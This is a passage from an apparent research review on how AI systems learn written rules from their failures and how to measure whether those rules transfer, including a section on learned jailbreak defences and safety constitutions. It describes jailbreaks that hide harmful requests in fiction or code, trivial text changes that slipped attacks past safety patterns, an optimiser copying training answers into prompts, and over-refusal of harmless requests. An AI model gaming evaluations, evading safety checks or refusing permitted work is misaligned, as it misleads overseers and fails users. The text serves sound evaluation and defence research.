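More abstraction increases the gain only if a × g, the value of the general part, is greater than s, the value of the details. With g = 5 and a = 0.8, the general part adds 4 points. The specific rule does better on similar questions if the details add 6 points there, but the general rule does better on a distant task if the same details lower the score by 2 points.

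The value of the details, s, depends on the distance between the source and the target. This fits the results of Kundu and colleagues, and it may explain why LEAP's low-level rules were competitive on questions from the same collection. But details don't always help within a single collection. The whole-task skills of Feng and colleagues hurt performance in a collection whose tasks shared steps but required different overall procedures.

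The fraction a depends on the model and on how much the rule leaves it to work out. Llama-2 did not benefit even from rules written by GPT-4, but text skills from subtasks improved Qwen3-4B, a much smaller but newer model, from 18.0% to 25.3% on office tasks. A weak model may be able to follow a broad procedure if the wording spells out definite steps. A strong model can still misuse general advice, as the models in *The Memory Trap* did when they followed notes that left out important conditions.

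The usefulness of the general part, g, depends on the quality of the rules it came from. Condensing the rules can remove repetition and incidental details, which may be why it partly repaired Gemini Pro's rules for HotpotQA. But it can't correct a mistaken diagnosis, and it can discard the items that made a good checklist useful.

None of these experiments measured the three quantities separately. Doing so would require writing the same lesson at several levels of abstraction, keeping the length equal, and testing each version with weaker and stronger models on both similar and distant tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying both levels and choosing between them with a validation set. This is sensible as long as the validation set includes the kinds of cases where people will use the rules.

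## How transfer is measured

Researchers can measure transfer on new cases that are close to the original failure or far from it. The table orders six tests from closest to farthest and shows which of the deadline rules each test is the first to catch.

| Test | Deadline example | Rule that first fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the failed case | 30 January + 1 month | D ("check dates carefully") |
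| Near variants | 29 and 31 January + 1 month | A (30 January only) |
| Random held-out cases | Any other January date + 1 month | E (always the last day) |
| Held-out topics | 31 August + 1 month | B (end of January) |
| Harder or different tasks | 1 month before 31 March | C, which covers only adding months |
| Another model | The same dates, a different assistant | Depends on that assistant's mistakes |

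Rule E passes on the near variants because the assistant gets all of them wrong without help, so only the random cases expose it.

Random selection is less reliable when cases come in groups. If ten questions concern one news article, a random division will usually put some in the training data and others in the test. A rule that records a fact from the article can then score well without helping with any other article. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all the questions about an article together, so that the test covers only new articles. Some tests go further and use harder or different tasks, such as Fu and colleagues' puzzles with more objects, or new kinds of attack in safety tests.

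If a rule fails on a second model, that does not necessarily mean it overfitted its cases, because it may correct a habit that only the first model has. Reusing one model's rules on another is also a different test from rerunning the method that produced them. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, separately for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps only the edits that raise its validation score. Their results show whether the methods work again with a second model, but not whether one model's rules help another.

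### Why rerunning failures misleads

Rerunning the failed cases is the cheapest test, but models often solve a case on the second attempt without any help. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks. It solves each of 100 easy tasks with probability 0.9 and each of 100 hard tasks with probability 0.3. On average:

1. The first round leaves 10 easy failures and 70 hard ones, 80 in total.
2. A second attempt, with no rule, solves 9 of the easy failures and 21 of the hard ones.
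3. The model has now solved 30 of its 80 failures, or 37.5%.

A developer who added a useless rule before the second attempt would seem to have fixed more than a third of the failures.

In general, let m be the average probability of solving a task and v the variance of that probability across tasks. A task with probability p enters the failure set with probability 1 − p, so the share of failures that a second attempt solves is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. This simplifies to:

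share solved on a rerun = m − v / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.6 and v is 0.09, which gives 0.6 − 0.09/0.4 = 0.375. If all the tasks were equally hard, v would be 0 and reruns would solve 60% of the failures.

Keeping only the tasks that fail three times in a row hardly helps. Almost all of those are hard tasks, and the model still solves about 30% of them on the fourth attempt. Rerunning the failures with and without the rule and comparing the results works better.

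*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. An agent that controls a computer through its screen had failed 24 attempts at a puzzle about unscrewing bolts. It retried from each failure with no memory of the failed attempt, with a record of it, and with its own written account of the probable cause and what to try next. Every retry failed, so the puzzle was too hard for the comparison to show whether the written account helped.

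The researchers also looked at how each retry ended, for example in the same failure as before or at the time limit. When they repeated 15 retries under identical conditions, eight ended differently. A single retry is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped making a particular mistake.

### Items fixed and items broken

If the model also reattempted the 120 tasks it solved in the first round, it would on average fail 9 of the 90 easy ones and 21 of the 30 hard ones. These 30 losses would cancel the 30 gains, but a developer who reruns only the failed tasks sees only the gains.

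*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* therefore counts the two kinds of change separately. An item is fixed if the system got it wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one, and broken if the reverse happened. The net change is the number fixed minus the number broken, and the churn is their sum. The table gives four of the paper's nine test results. The last column uses a sign test, also called McNemar's test, to give the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed item was equally likely to be fixed or broken.

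| Task and model | Test items | Fixed | Broken | Net | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0.2% |
| Following format instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 1.3% |
| Six exam subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 34% |
| Recognising hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 100% |

In the exam subjects, the model had a net gain of eight correct answers but made 23 new mistakes, and the gain could easily be due to chance. In the hearsay task, where the model decides whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under American law, accuracy barely changed, although a third of the outcomes did. In five of the nine results, the number of outcomes that changed was at least five times the net change in correct answers.

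Some outcomes change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. When researchers ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 format questions, GPT-4o-mini's outcome changed on one question, even at temperature zero. A revised prompt changed ten outcomes on the same questions, although that comparison started from a different prompt. Running the system twice without rules gives a baseline for this variation.

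The researchers also measured the effect of leaking test questions to the optimiser. They used an earlier version of their optimiser on 64 hearsay questions, of which the model initially got 68.8% right. Accuracy rose to 73.4% (three more questions) when they withheld the test questions from the optimiser and to 95.3% (17 more) when they supplied them as feedback. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a developer who reported the higher figure would greatly overstate transfer.

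### How choosing the best candidate inflates its score

A short calculation shows how much luck can add to the winner's validation score. Suppose seven prompts are equally good, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 on 24 tasks. If scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.29, the standard error of each prompt's average is:

0.29 / √24 ≈ 0.059

The largest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore look better than it is by about 1.35 × 0.059, or 0.08.

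These numbers match a real experiment by Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. The experiment tested all seven prompts on the same tasks, so their scores were not independent. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.38 between the first prompt's score and the winner's score on a given task. If all seven prompts were this correlated, the expected lead from luck would be 0.08 × √(1 − 0.38), or about 0.06.

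Giummarra and colleagues replace the 1.35 with √(2 ln k), where k is the number of candidates. For seven candidates this gives 1.97, which is too high because, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out, the approximation works only when k is large. They also ran a simulation, which is more useful. They took the differences between a candidate's scores and the original prompt's, subtracted the average difference, flipped signs at random, and recorded the best of k simulated candidates.

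With DeepSeek on competition mathematics, SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 validation questions. In the simulation, luck alone produced a median lead of 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual validation gain was 6.0 points, of which 0.4 remained on 250 held-out problems. GEPA compared three prompts on 100 questions, for which luck produced a median lead of 1.9 points and rarely more than 4.9. Its validation gain was also 6.0 points, of which 4.4 remained on the held-out problems. SkillOpt kept less of its gain because it had made more attempts on fewer questions.

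A gain on validation questions can disappear on held-out questions for reasons other than luck. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt scored 15.6 points above its starting document on the validation questions but 3.2 points below a plain prompt on 500 held-out questions. The starting document scored only 62.0 on the validation questions, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out ones. The accepted edit may have fixed a fault in the starting document that the plain prompt never had.

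*SPLICE* (2026), which studies another prompt optimiser, reports a simpler case from a sentiment-grading task. The chosen prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on validation questions (59.9% against 54.0%), but by only 0.1 points on the test (56.3% against 56.2%).

More validation questions reduce the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B on three tasks and scored the results on 600 held-out questions. With 16 validation questions, the gains were:

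| Gain in accuracy (points) | On 16 validation questions | On 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type of answer | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting messages from bank customers | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School arithmetic | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made the reported gain more accurate but didn't improve GEPA's prompts. The researchers also tried scoring only the first and last prompts, using 64 questions that nobody had used for selection. In their own revision loops with 16 validation questions, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Many of the gains people want to measure are no larger than that, and the researchers estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

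### A research agent tested on new topics

Lumer and colleagues studied an agent that answered questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. One part of the agent planned the work and wrote the report, and the other searched the articles. Both used GPT-5.4. GEPA rewrote both parts' prompts using GPT-5.5, which received records of the agent's runs and comments on its weakest citations.

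A report scored 0 if its answer was wrong. Otherwise, its score was a weighted average of four measures: whether the links worked, whether the sources were relevant, whether they supported the specific claims, and whether the citations were correctly numbered. Language models judged relevance and support, and helped judge answers that a simple text comparison couldn't settle.

The researchers divided the questions by source article, so that no topic appeared in more than one group. They used 24 training questions on 12 topics, 24 validation questions on another 12, and 500 test questions on 254 others. GEPA produced six new prompt pairs in 240 runs of the agent. The table compares the original pair with the one that did best on the validation questions.

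| Questions | Original prompts | Chosen prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation questions | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 test questions on new topics | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| 24 training questions | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| 96 new questions on training topics | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.112 |

The gain on new topics was less than half the validation gain, but its 95% interval, 0.051 to 0.107, excluded zero. Of the 500 questions on new topics, the score rose on 287 and fell on 147. The interval may be slightly too narrow because it treats the questions as independent, although there were about two per topic. Two further optimisation runs with different random seeds gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The gap between validation and held-out gains varied much more, from 0.034 to 0.160, which is consistent with luck on the 24 validation questions causing much of it.

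Several of the new rules were general. They required the agent to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. But GPT-5.5 had also copied training questions and their answers into the prompts. The copied material filled 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the search prompt.

The key is unlikely to explain the inflated validation score, because the data was split by topic and the validation questions were on different topics from the training questions. When Lumer and colleagues tested the key on the questions it contained, the gain was 0.090, close to the gain on new topics. The agent answered 92% of these questions correctly with either prompt. Some entries in the key did not match the correct answers.

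They conclude that the key earned no reward. With only 24 questions, the margin of error on the 0.090 is roughly 0.13 either way, so that figure alone can't rule out that the key was useful. The unchanged 92% is more informative, but at that accuracy the agent had only two wrong answers left to correct. An answer key could help much more on a task where the agent can't already find the answers. The model in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* faced such a task, since it initially got almost a third of the leaked hearsay questions wrong.

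The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 100 held-out questions to see whether a person could have written the rules without a search. The original prompt scored 0.684, the prompts chosen by the search scored 0.767, and what they call a hand-written recipe scored 0.731. The recipe achieved about 57% of the chosen prompts' gain over the original.

The researchers made the recipe by deleting the answer key and two examples that contained answers from the chosen prompts. It therefore tests how well the discovered rules work without the key, and isn't evidence of what a person would have written independently. The recipe's advantage over the original has a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.106, and its deficit against the full prompts is equally uncertain. These 100 questions are too few to determine whether the deleted text was useless or contributed nearly half of the gain.

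### Itemised feedback and single scores

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the feedback that GPT-5.5 received while rewriting the prompts. They ran GEPA twice under each of four conditions and tested the resulting prompts on 120 questions about new topics. The average held-out gain was 0.075 with separate comments on links, relevance and support, and −0.021 with a single overall score. A coarser version of the itemised score gave 0.079, and scoring each report three times gave 0.059.

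The researchers attribute transfer to itemised feedback. This is plausible, because the rule-writing model can't distinguish a broken link from an irrelevant source using only a low overall score. But each condition had only two runs. In one of the two runs with a single score, GEPA found no improvement to accept, so the negative average depends largely on the other run. The result supports giving a diagnosis with each failure, but the experiment is too small to show how much the diagnosis helps.

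The judges are another limitation. One of the researchers checked 45 citations by hand and agreed with the judge of factual support on 80% and with the judge of relevance on 78%. The agent, the optimiser and the judges all used OpenAI models, which could favour one another's style. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged 12 of the held-out questions instead, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. This is some evidence against such a bias, but it comes from only 12 questions. All the questions also came from one news collection, so the experiment measured transfer to new topics but not to a different kind of work.

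### Controls

A run without rules shows whether adding the rules changed the score, but not which part of the added text was responsible. To find out, researchers can delete only the rules in question and keep the rest of the prompt, as Lumer and colleagues did with the answer key. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) used this control for a prompt telling AI companions when to mention things they remember about a user. One judge preferred the replies written with the full prompt in 55 comparisons and those written without its memory rules in 46, with 59 ties. Another judge preferred the full prompt in 70 and the prompt without memory rules in 58, with 32 ties. Both results slightly favour the rules, but margins this small could easily arise by chance.

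A stricter control replaces the rules with irrelevant text of equal length. Alazraki and colleagues' test of written corrections did not include this control. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) used replacements to study why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. Replacing the record of the failure with a record of a different failed call removed most of the effect, which suggests that the models were mainly copying the call from the transcript. The length of the error message did not explain the copying, since its estimated strength was 14.5 nats compared with a short neutral message and 16.6 nats compared with a neutral message as long as the original error.

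*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) varied the quality of the advice while keeping its subject the same. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of useful and harmful skills for the same situations, and another model attempted 30 tasks in simulated phone apps. It completed 23% of them without skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with harmful ones. If the difference between useful and harmful skills is real, the useful ones apparently helped because of their content. But the difference is only about six tasks, and the results include no estimate of uncertainty.

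A fair comparison between rules and raw examples gives both the same space, but setting the same token limit for both doesn't guarantee this. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) limited both unedited and rewritten memories to 2,048 tokens, but the unedited ones averaged 2,004 tokens and the rewritten ones about 1,500.

Testing a hand-written prompt helps show whether an automatic search was worth running. Giummarra and colleagues used a one-line instruction as the baseline for both GEPA's automatic search and a prompt that a person wrote following standard advice. On mathematics, the hand-written prompt raised the two models' accuracy by 2.0 and 4.0 points, while GEPA raised it by 5.6 and 7.6. On HotpotQA, the hand-written prompt lowered their scores by 2.1 and 2.4 points and GEPA did no better than the one-line instruction, so comparing GEPA only with the hand-written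 prompt would have made it look useful.

Researchers also need to have the model write its rules more than once, as Lumer and colleagues did in their three runs, because testing one set of rules on more questions doesn't show how good the next set would be.

### The smallest useful design

The number of test cases depends on how large a gain the developer wants to detect and how many outcomes the rules change. Let g be the true gain and q the share of cases that the rules either fix or break. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent cases is about:

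n = 7.85 × (q − g²) / g²

If the rules change a quarter of the outcomes, a gain of 10 points takes about 190 cases and a gain of 5 points about 780. A developer who expects a gain of about 10 points could use the following design:

1. Before anyone reads the cases, divide them by topic, document or user into training, validation and test groups. Draw the 200 test cases from all requests, including those the system already handles well.
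2. Write and choose the rules three times from the beginning, with different random seeds, and fix all three sets before opening the test group.
3. Run the test cases twice without rules, once with each set of rules, and once with irrelevant rules of the same length.
4. Report the items fixed and broken by each set, and compare them with the changes between the two runs without rules.

This takes six runs of 200 cases, or 1,200 attempts. Without the irrelevant rules, a developer could show that the score rose, but not that the content of the rules raised it. Three sets of rules are enough to reveal a result that depends on one lucky set, but too few to estimate how much the sets vary.

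Showing that the rules are worth writing also requires runs in which the model gets hand-written rules or the raw failures instead. Showing that the rules transfer to harder tasks or to another model requires running the same test on a separate set of harder tasks or on a second model.

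## Learned constitutions and safety rules on new cases

A random sample of requests shows how often a rule fails in ordinary use. This average can mislead for a safety rule, because people who want harmful help can search for requests that the rule fails on. Suppose a rule stops every attack in nine families of attacks but only 40% of those in a tenth. If a tester draws equally from all ten families, 6% of attacks succeed. An attacker who uses only the tenth succeeds 60% of the time, and has a 94% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

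Many of these attacks, known as jailbreaks, put a harmful request inside a disguise such as a story or a piece of code. Attacks with the same disguise form a family. A held-out prompt from a known family puts a new request in an old disguise, so a rule that recognises the disguise can stop it without stopping attacks in any other disguise, just as Rule B helps only in January. To test whether safety rules work on new families, a tester has to withhold a whole family from the model that writes the rules. Even then, the test covers only attacks that already exist. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that fixed collections of attacks lose their value once defenders adapt, and has people submit new attacks against a defended agent in repeated rounds.

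Testers also need harmless requests, because a rule that refuses everything stops every attack. A failure set of only successful attacks can't show that a rule refuses too much. Attacks are usually rare, so even a small rise in refusals of harmless requests affects many people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a rule stops half of the attacks but refuses an extra 6% of harmless requests. In every 100,000 requests, it will stop 50 attacks and refuse about 6,000 more harmless requests. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains a model's weights instead of writing rules, measures both refusal of harmful prompts and compliance with harmless ones, including some that resemble attacks.

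### A new rule after each successful attack

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, built a defence that starts with no rules and learns from attacks that succeed. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A model labels the request's disguise, using a label already in memory, "other" or "benign".
2. The system retrieves up to two rules with that label, or the most similar ones if no label matches.
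3. A model decides from these rules whether to refuse outright, refuse more gently or answer.
4. A model scores the answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack.
5. If the attack succeeded and its label was not "benign", a model writes a rule that describes the disguise and leaves out the harmful topic.

Because of the condition in the last step, no rule applies when the model mistakes an attack for a harmless request, and the system learns nothing even when the attack succeeds.

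Hu and Hooi tested the defence against four families of attack with 520 harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 15–57%, depending on the family, to 0.4–3.5%. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview, almost no attacks succeeded after the first 20 in each family. Some of the lowest figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports success rates of 0.1%, but one success in 520 attempts would be 0.2%.

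These results show transfer only within a family. Hu and Hooi emptied the memory before each family, so it held only rules from earlier failures with the same disguise. In their example of a reused rule, the second attack repeats the first almost word for word but with a different harmful goal. They did not test whether rules from three families help against the fourth. They also claim that the defence withstands an attack that combines disguises to avoid triggering the rules, but give no figures.

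Most of the protection may not depend on remembered rules. AegisLLM, a rival defence that stores nothing between requests, let through an average of 2.0% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.6% for Hu and Hooi's system.

The rules also made the system refuse more harmless requests. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. With an empty memory, the system refused 3.6% of the harmless requests, the same as the model without the defence. After learning rules from all four families, it refused 9.6%. This increase contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that refusals do not increase as the memory grows.

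Hu and Hooi attribute the increase in refusals to the labelling step, which mistook some of these requests for attacks, and not to the accumulation of rules. But a wrong label does no harm while the memory is empty, because the system has no rule to apply, so the increase depends on both the wrong labels and the accumulated rules. They measured refusals only at the start and the end, so their results don't show whether the rate would keep rising with more families. Accuracy on general knowledge and school arithmetic fell by about two points at most, but such questions rarely look like attacks and would not reveal this problem.

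### Attacks withheld from the rule-writing model

The 2024 method *IterAlign* has GPT-4 write principles from a model's failures, then trains that model on answers revised to follow them. The researchers tested the trained model on new questions about common falsehoods and new pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Neither test held out a family of attacks or measured refusals of harmless requests.

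With one collection of failures, Llama-2-7B's harmlessness score rose from 62.1% to 77.6% and its helpfulness score fell from 67.8% to 64.4%. Each category had about 50 questions, so the drop in helpfulness is about two answers. The gains tended to be larger when the failures resembled the test questions.

One of the paper's main comparisons also appears to rest on an error. It reports an overall score of 81.4% for Llama-2-7B after training on another collection, and presents this as better than the 78.3% Meta achieved with human feedback. But the four category scores behind the 81.4% imply an overall score of about 69%.

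Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, ran a test closer to the one that Hu and Hooi left out. Their system gives a model a safety prompt, checks for patterns of suspicious wording, and adds instructions when a pattern matches. Another model reads recent failures, including harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, and proposes one change at a time. The researchers use a separate set of cases to decide whether to keep each change, and they reject any that increases harmful answers on that set.

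The researchers used five kinds of disguise but withheld two, fiction and academic framing, until the final test. The system began with hand-written rules and learned from the failures of Claude Haiku 4.5. They then also tried the result on GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | No system | Hand-written rules | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
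| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

On Haiku, requests in the withheld fiction framing succeeded 13.3% of the time with the learned rules, compared with 0% without the system. This is about two answers in 15, so the exact rate means little. Both learned rules that survived selection were meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. One barred refusals on general legal grounds for requests outside a list of harms. On the selection cases, this rule had reduced refusals without adding harmful answers.

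GPT-5.3-Codex had not refused any of the harmless requests to begin with, so these permissions had nothing to correct. Compared with no system, the learned rules corrected four of its results and made ten wrong. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Khan and colleagues later restricted the permissions to requests in which the patterns found no sign of danger. Trivial changes to the text of attacks cut the share that the patterns recognised from 38.7% to 0.4%, so disguised attacks received the permissions meant for harmless requests. On such attacks, agents were more likely to carry out harmful tasks with the system than without it. Adding a step that restores the normal text raised the share recognised to 45.8%, but attackers can look for other ways around the patterns.

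In another test on six models, the system reduced unsafe answers from 12.9% to 7.1% on one model and from 10.2% to 3.6% on another. The researchers call both reductions significant, but neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing six models. Attacks succeeded about as often whether or not they matched a pattern. One hand-written measure, which marks outside documents as data rather than instructions, by itself stopped every instruction hidden in a document on all six models. It is therefore unclear how much the learned rules contributed.

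### Short constitutions for private information

In *MAC*, Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how to mark private information in legal, financial and medical documents, a task without an attacker. Each constitution starts empty. After each batch of eight documents, a model reviews the private phrases the tagger missed and the phrases it wrongly marked, then adds, edits or removes one rule. The change stays only if it improves the score on that batch, and the researchers use 16 validation documents to choose which version to keep. The instructions forbid copying private phrases into the rules.

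The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 16 held-out documents per field. The models are versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 14 billion weights.

| Model and method | Legal | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, GEPA | 12.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| 3 billion, MAC | 36.0 | 30.1 | 9.7 |
| 14 billion, GEPA | 50.1 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| 14 billion, MAC | 67.3 | 45.5 | 26.7 |

MAC beat GEPA and a third method in eight of the nine combinations of field and model size. Its constitutions had nine rules on average, and its prompts were about 30% shorter than GEPA's. But the scores are imprecise because there were so few documents. In a second experiment, the larger model scored only 16.3 on healthcare with a MAC constitution, about the same as with GEPA.

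That experiment also suggests the rules left out a lot of useful information. Adding the five most similar training documents to the prompt raised the healthcare score from 16.3 to 49.6. The researchers did not report a score for the documents alone, so how much the rules contributed to the 49.6 is unknown.

The smallest model often wrote short, repetitive rules, and two of its first three legal rules were about marking dates. Under its medical rules, the tagger was to leave most clinical terms unmarked, whereas under the largest model's rules it was to mark diagnoses and procedures. The medical collection labels many such details as private, which may be why the smallest model did worse than GEPA there. Thareja and colleagues suggest that it could not work out the causes of such complicated errors.

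They then trained the small model on records of the larger model working on medical and financial documents, and the small model's legal score rose from 36.0 to 59.0. The training covered the tagger as well as the parts that write rules, so the improvement does not show that the rules got better. The researchers did not test a constitution from one field on another, or on text written to avoid detection.

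### A long constitution that worked on new cases

A short constitution of nine rules is easy for a person to check, but it does not always transfer better than a longer one. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) reports its best overall result with one of its longest constitutions. Its rules come from imagined dangers rather than observed failures. A model suggests a hazard, such as a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it to a photograph of a home or office. The model then writes instructions that a robot might receive in that scene, along with rules against the dangerous ones.

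To amend a rule, a model invents a situation in which following the rule would lead to a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover that situation. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law against injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This process supplies cases in which a rule should not apply, but the model both invents the cases and decides what the right behaviour would be.

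The researchers tested the constitutions on scenes and instructions that were not used to write them. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each instruction violated the constitution, and the researchers compared its answers with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second version of the test, they prompted the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

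| Constitution | Characters | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy with reversed values (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's laws after 10 amendments | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| "Good Person" after 1 amendment | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 science-fiction rules after 2 amendments | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
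| 128 robot rules | 12,520 | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| 128 robot rules after 10 amendments | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

Ten amendments lengthened the 128 robot rules by a factor of 24 and made them more accurate on new cases in both versions of the test. Accuracy would not have risen if the extra text had only recorded details of the training scenes. Length-based bounds allow a larger generalization gap for a longer text, but they don't predict one.

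Accuracy rose by 17.5 points when the model's values were reversed and by 2.1 points in the normal test. When the model kept its ordinary values, a constitution of 929 characters did better than the longest one. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that detailed rules depend less on the model's idea of what is good. For example, reversing a model's values changes how it interprets an appeal to goodness, but not a rule against leaving a fenced area. Kundu and colleagues' general principles also depended on how the model interpreted them.

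Adding text did not always help. Asimov's laws scored worse in both versions of the test after ten amendments, and a single amendment to the 128 robot rules lowered their average from 74.5% to 72.5%. The 84.3% may also be partly luck, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions. The 32 science-fiction rules scored within two points of it and were a twenty-fourth as long, which matters if a robot has to read the constitution before every decision.

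The reversed prompt is also a single fixed instruction, whereas a real attacker could search for gaps between the rules. The evidence that rules transfer to a different source of cases is better. On situations based on hospital injury reports, Gemini was 89.7% accurate without a constitution and 94.7% accurate with one whose rules came from the edited photographs.

### Rules for rare but serious cases

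Methods that remove narrow rules can also remove rules about rare dangers. An early example is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which starts from preferences between pairs of answers rather than from failures. A model proposes principles that could explain each preference, and the system merges similar ones and tests those that remain on all the pairs. It drops principles that predict the preferences badly and, by default, any that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by their number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

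The principles worked on unseen data. In one experiment, the researchers reversed people's choices so that GPT-4o could not succeed by following its own preferences. They wrote constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. Claude models could also use the constitution, with some loss of accuracy. Removing the testing and filtering steps lowered performance on all four datasets tested, but the researchers removed both steps together, so the result does not show whether the 10% threshold helped.

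The threshold is meant to remove principles that are too specific to generalize. This makes sense for summarising preferences, but how often a rule applies doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. If one rule prevents a $1 loss in 20% of requests and another prevents a $10,000 loss in one request in 1,000, the first saves an average of 20 cents per request and the second saves $10. The filter would keep the first rule and drop the second, even though the second saves 50 times as much.

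A small sample probably won't contain the dangerous case, so lowering the threshold would not be enough. If the case occurs once in 1,000 requests, 65 random requests have only a 6% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 requests, and a test with 30 such cases would require about 30,000. Developers can avoid this problem by creating dangerous cases on purpose and reporting their results separately from the average. They also need to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, since frequency data doesn't measure severity. If attackers are involved, past frequency is also a poor guide to future frequency, because a rare request can become common once people discover that it works.

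A selection test can have the same effect as a frequency threshold. Khan and colleagues' system keeps a change only if it improves results on the selection cases. It rejected one new pattern for detecting jailbreaks because the pattern changed none of those results. The pattern may have been useless, or the selection cases may not have included the attacks it would have caught.

Hu and Hooi's system, by contrast, can keep a rule after a single successful attack, however rare. But it doesn't test the rule on harmless requests before adding it to the memory. Such a test could have caught some of the new refusals on XSTest. A developer could instead accept a rule for a rare attack if it stops variants written to test it and doesn't make the model refuse similar harmless requests. None of these studies compared that policy with a frequency threshold.

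## When adding or rewriting rules lowers performance

A system that adds a rule after every failure soon has more rules than a model can use well. Most systems therefore consolidate, rewriting many recorded cases or earlier rules into a shorter set. Consolidation can help, as it partly did with Gemini Pro's wordy rules in LEAP, but it can also lose information that the rules contained.

In one-pass consolidation, the model sees all the cases at once and writes one set of rules. In streamed consolidation, it sees its current rules and a few new cases, rewrites the rules, and repeats this as more cases arrive. An agent in everyday use usually has to use streamed consolidation because its cases arrive over time.

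Suppose the deadline assistant's memory holds Rule C, which uses the last day of the month only if the date doesn't exist. Then two requests arrive about bills payable at the end of the following month. The model might merge Rule C and the new cases into Rule E, "for monthly deadlines, answer with the last day of the next month". If the system has deleted the earlier cases, the next rewrite starts from Rule E, and nothing in the memory shows that Rule E is missing a condition.

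A rule can lose a condition over many rewrites even when each rewrite is likely to keep it. If each rewrite keeps the condition with probability r and later cases never restore it, the condition survives k rewrites with probability r^k. For r = 0.98, that is 36% after 50 rewrites and 2% after 190.

### Nineteen solved puzzles

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on ARC-AGI-style puzzles, where the solver works out from examples how to transform a grid of coloured cells. GPT-5.4 wrote rules from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory.

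After one-pass consolidation, GPT-5.4 still solved 18 or all 19 puzzles (the paper gives both figures). In the streamed version, it updated the memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, making 190 updates. It then solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%), although its memory came from correct solutions to those same puzzles.

Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles, since a model usually fails some previously solved tasks when it retries them. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming, a much smaller difference.

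They also tested 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. It solved 58.5% of these on average, or about 19.3 per run. If the original 19 puzzles are among the 33, the other 14 contribute at least 7 solutions per run, leaving at most 12.3 for the 19. GPT-5.4 would then solve at most about 65% of the 19 without memory, so 100% would not be a fair baseline.

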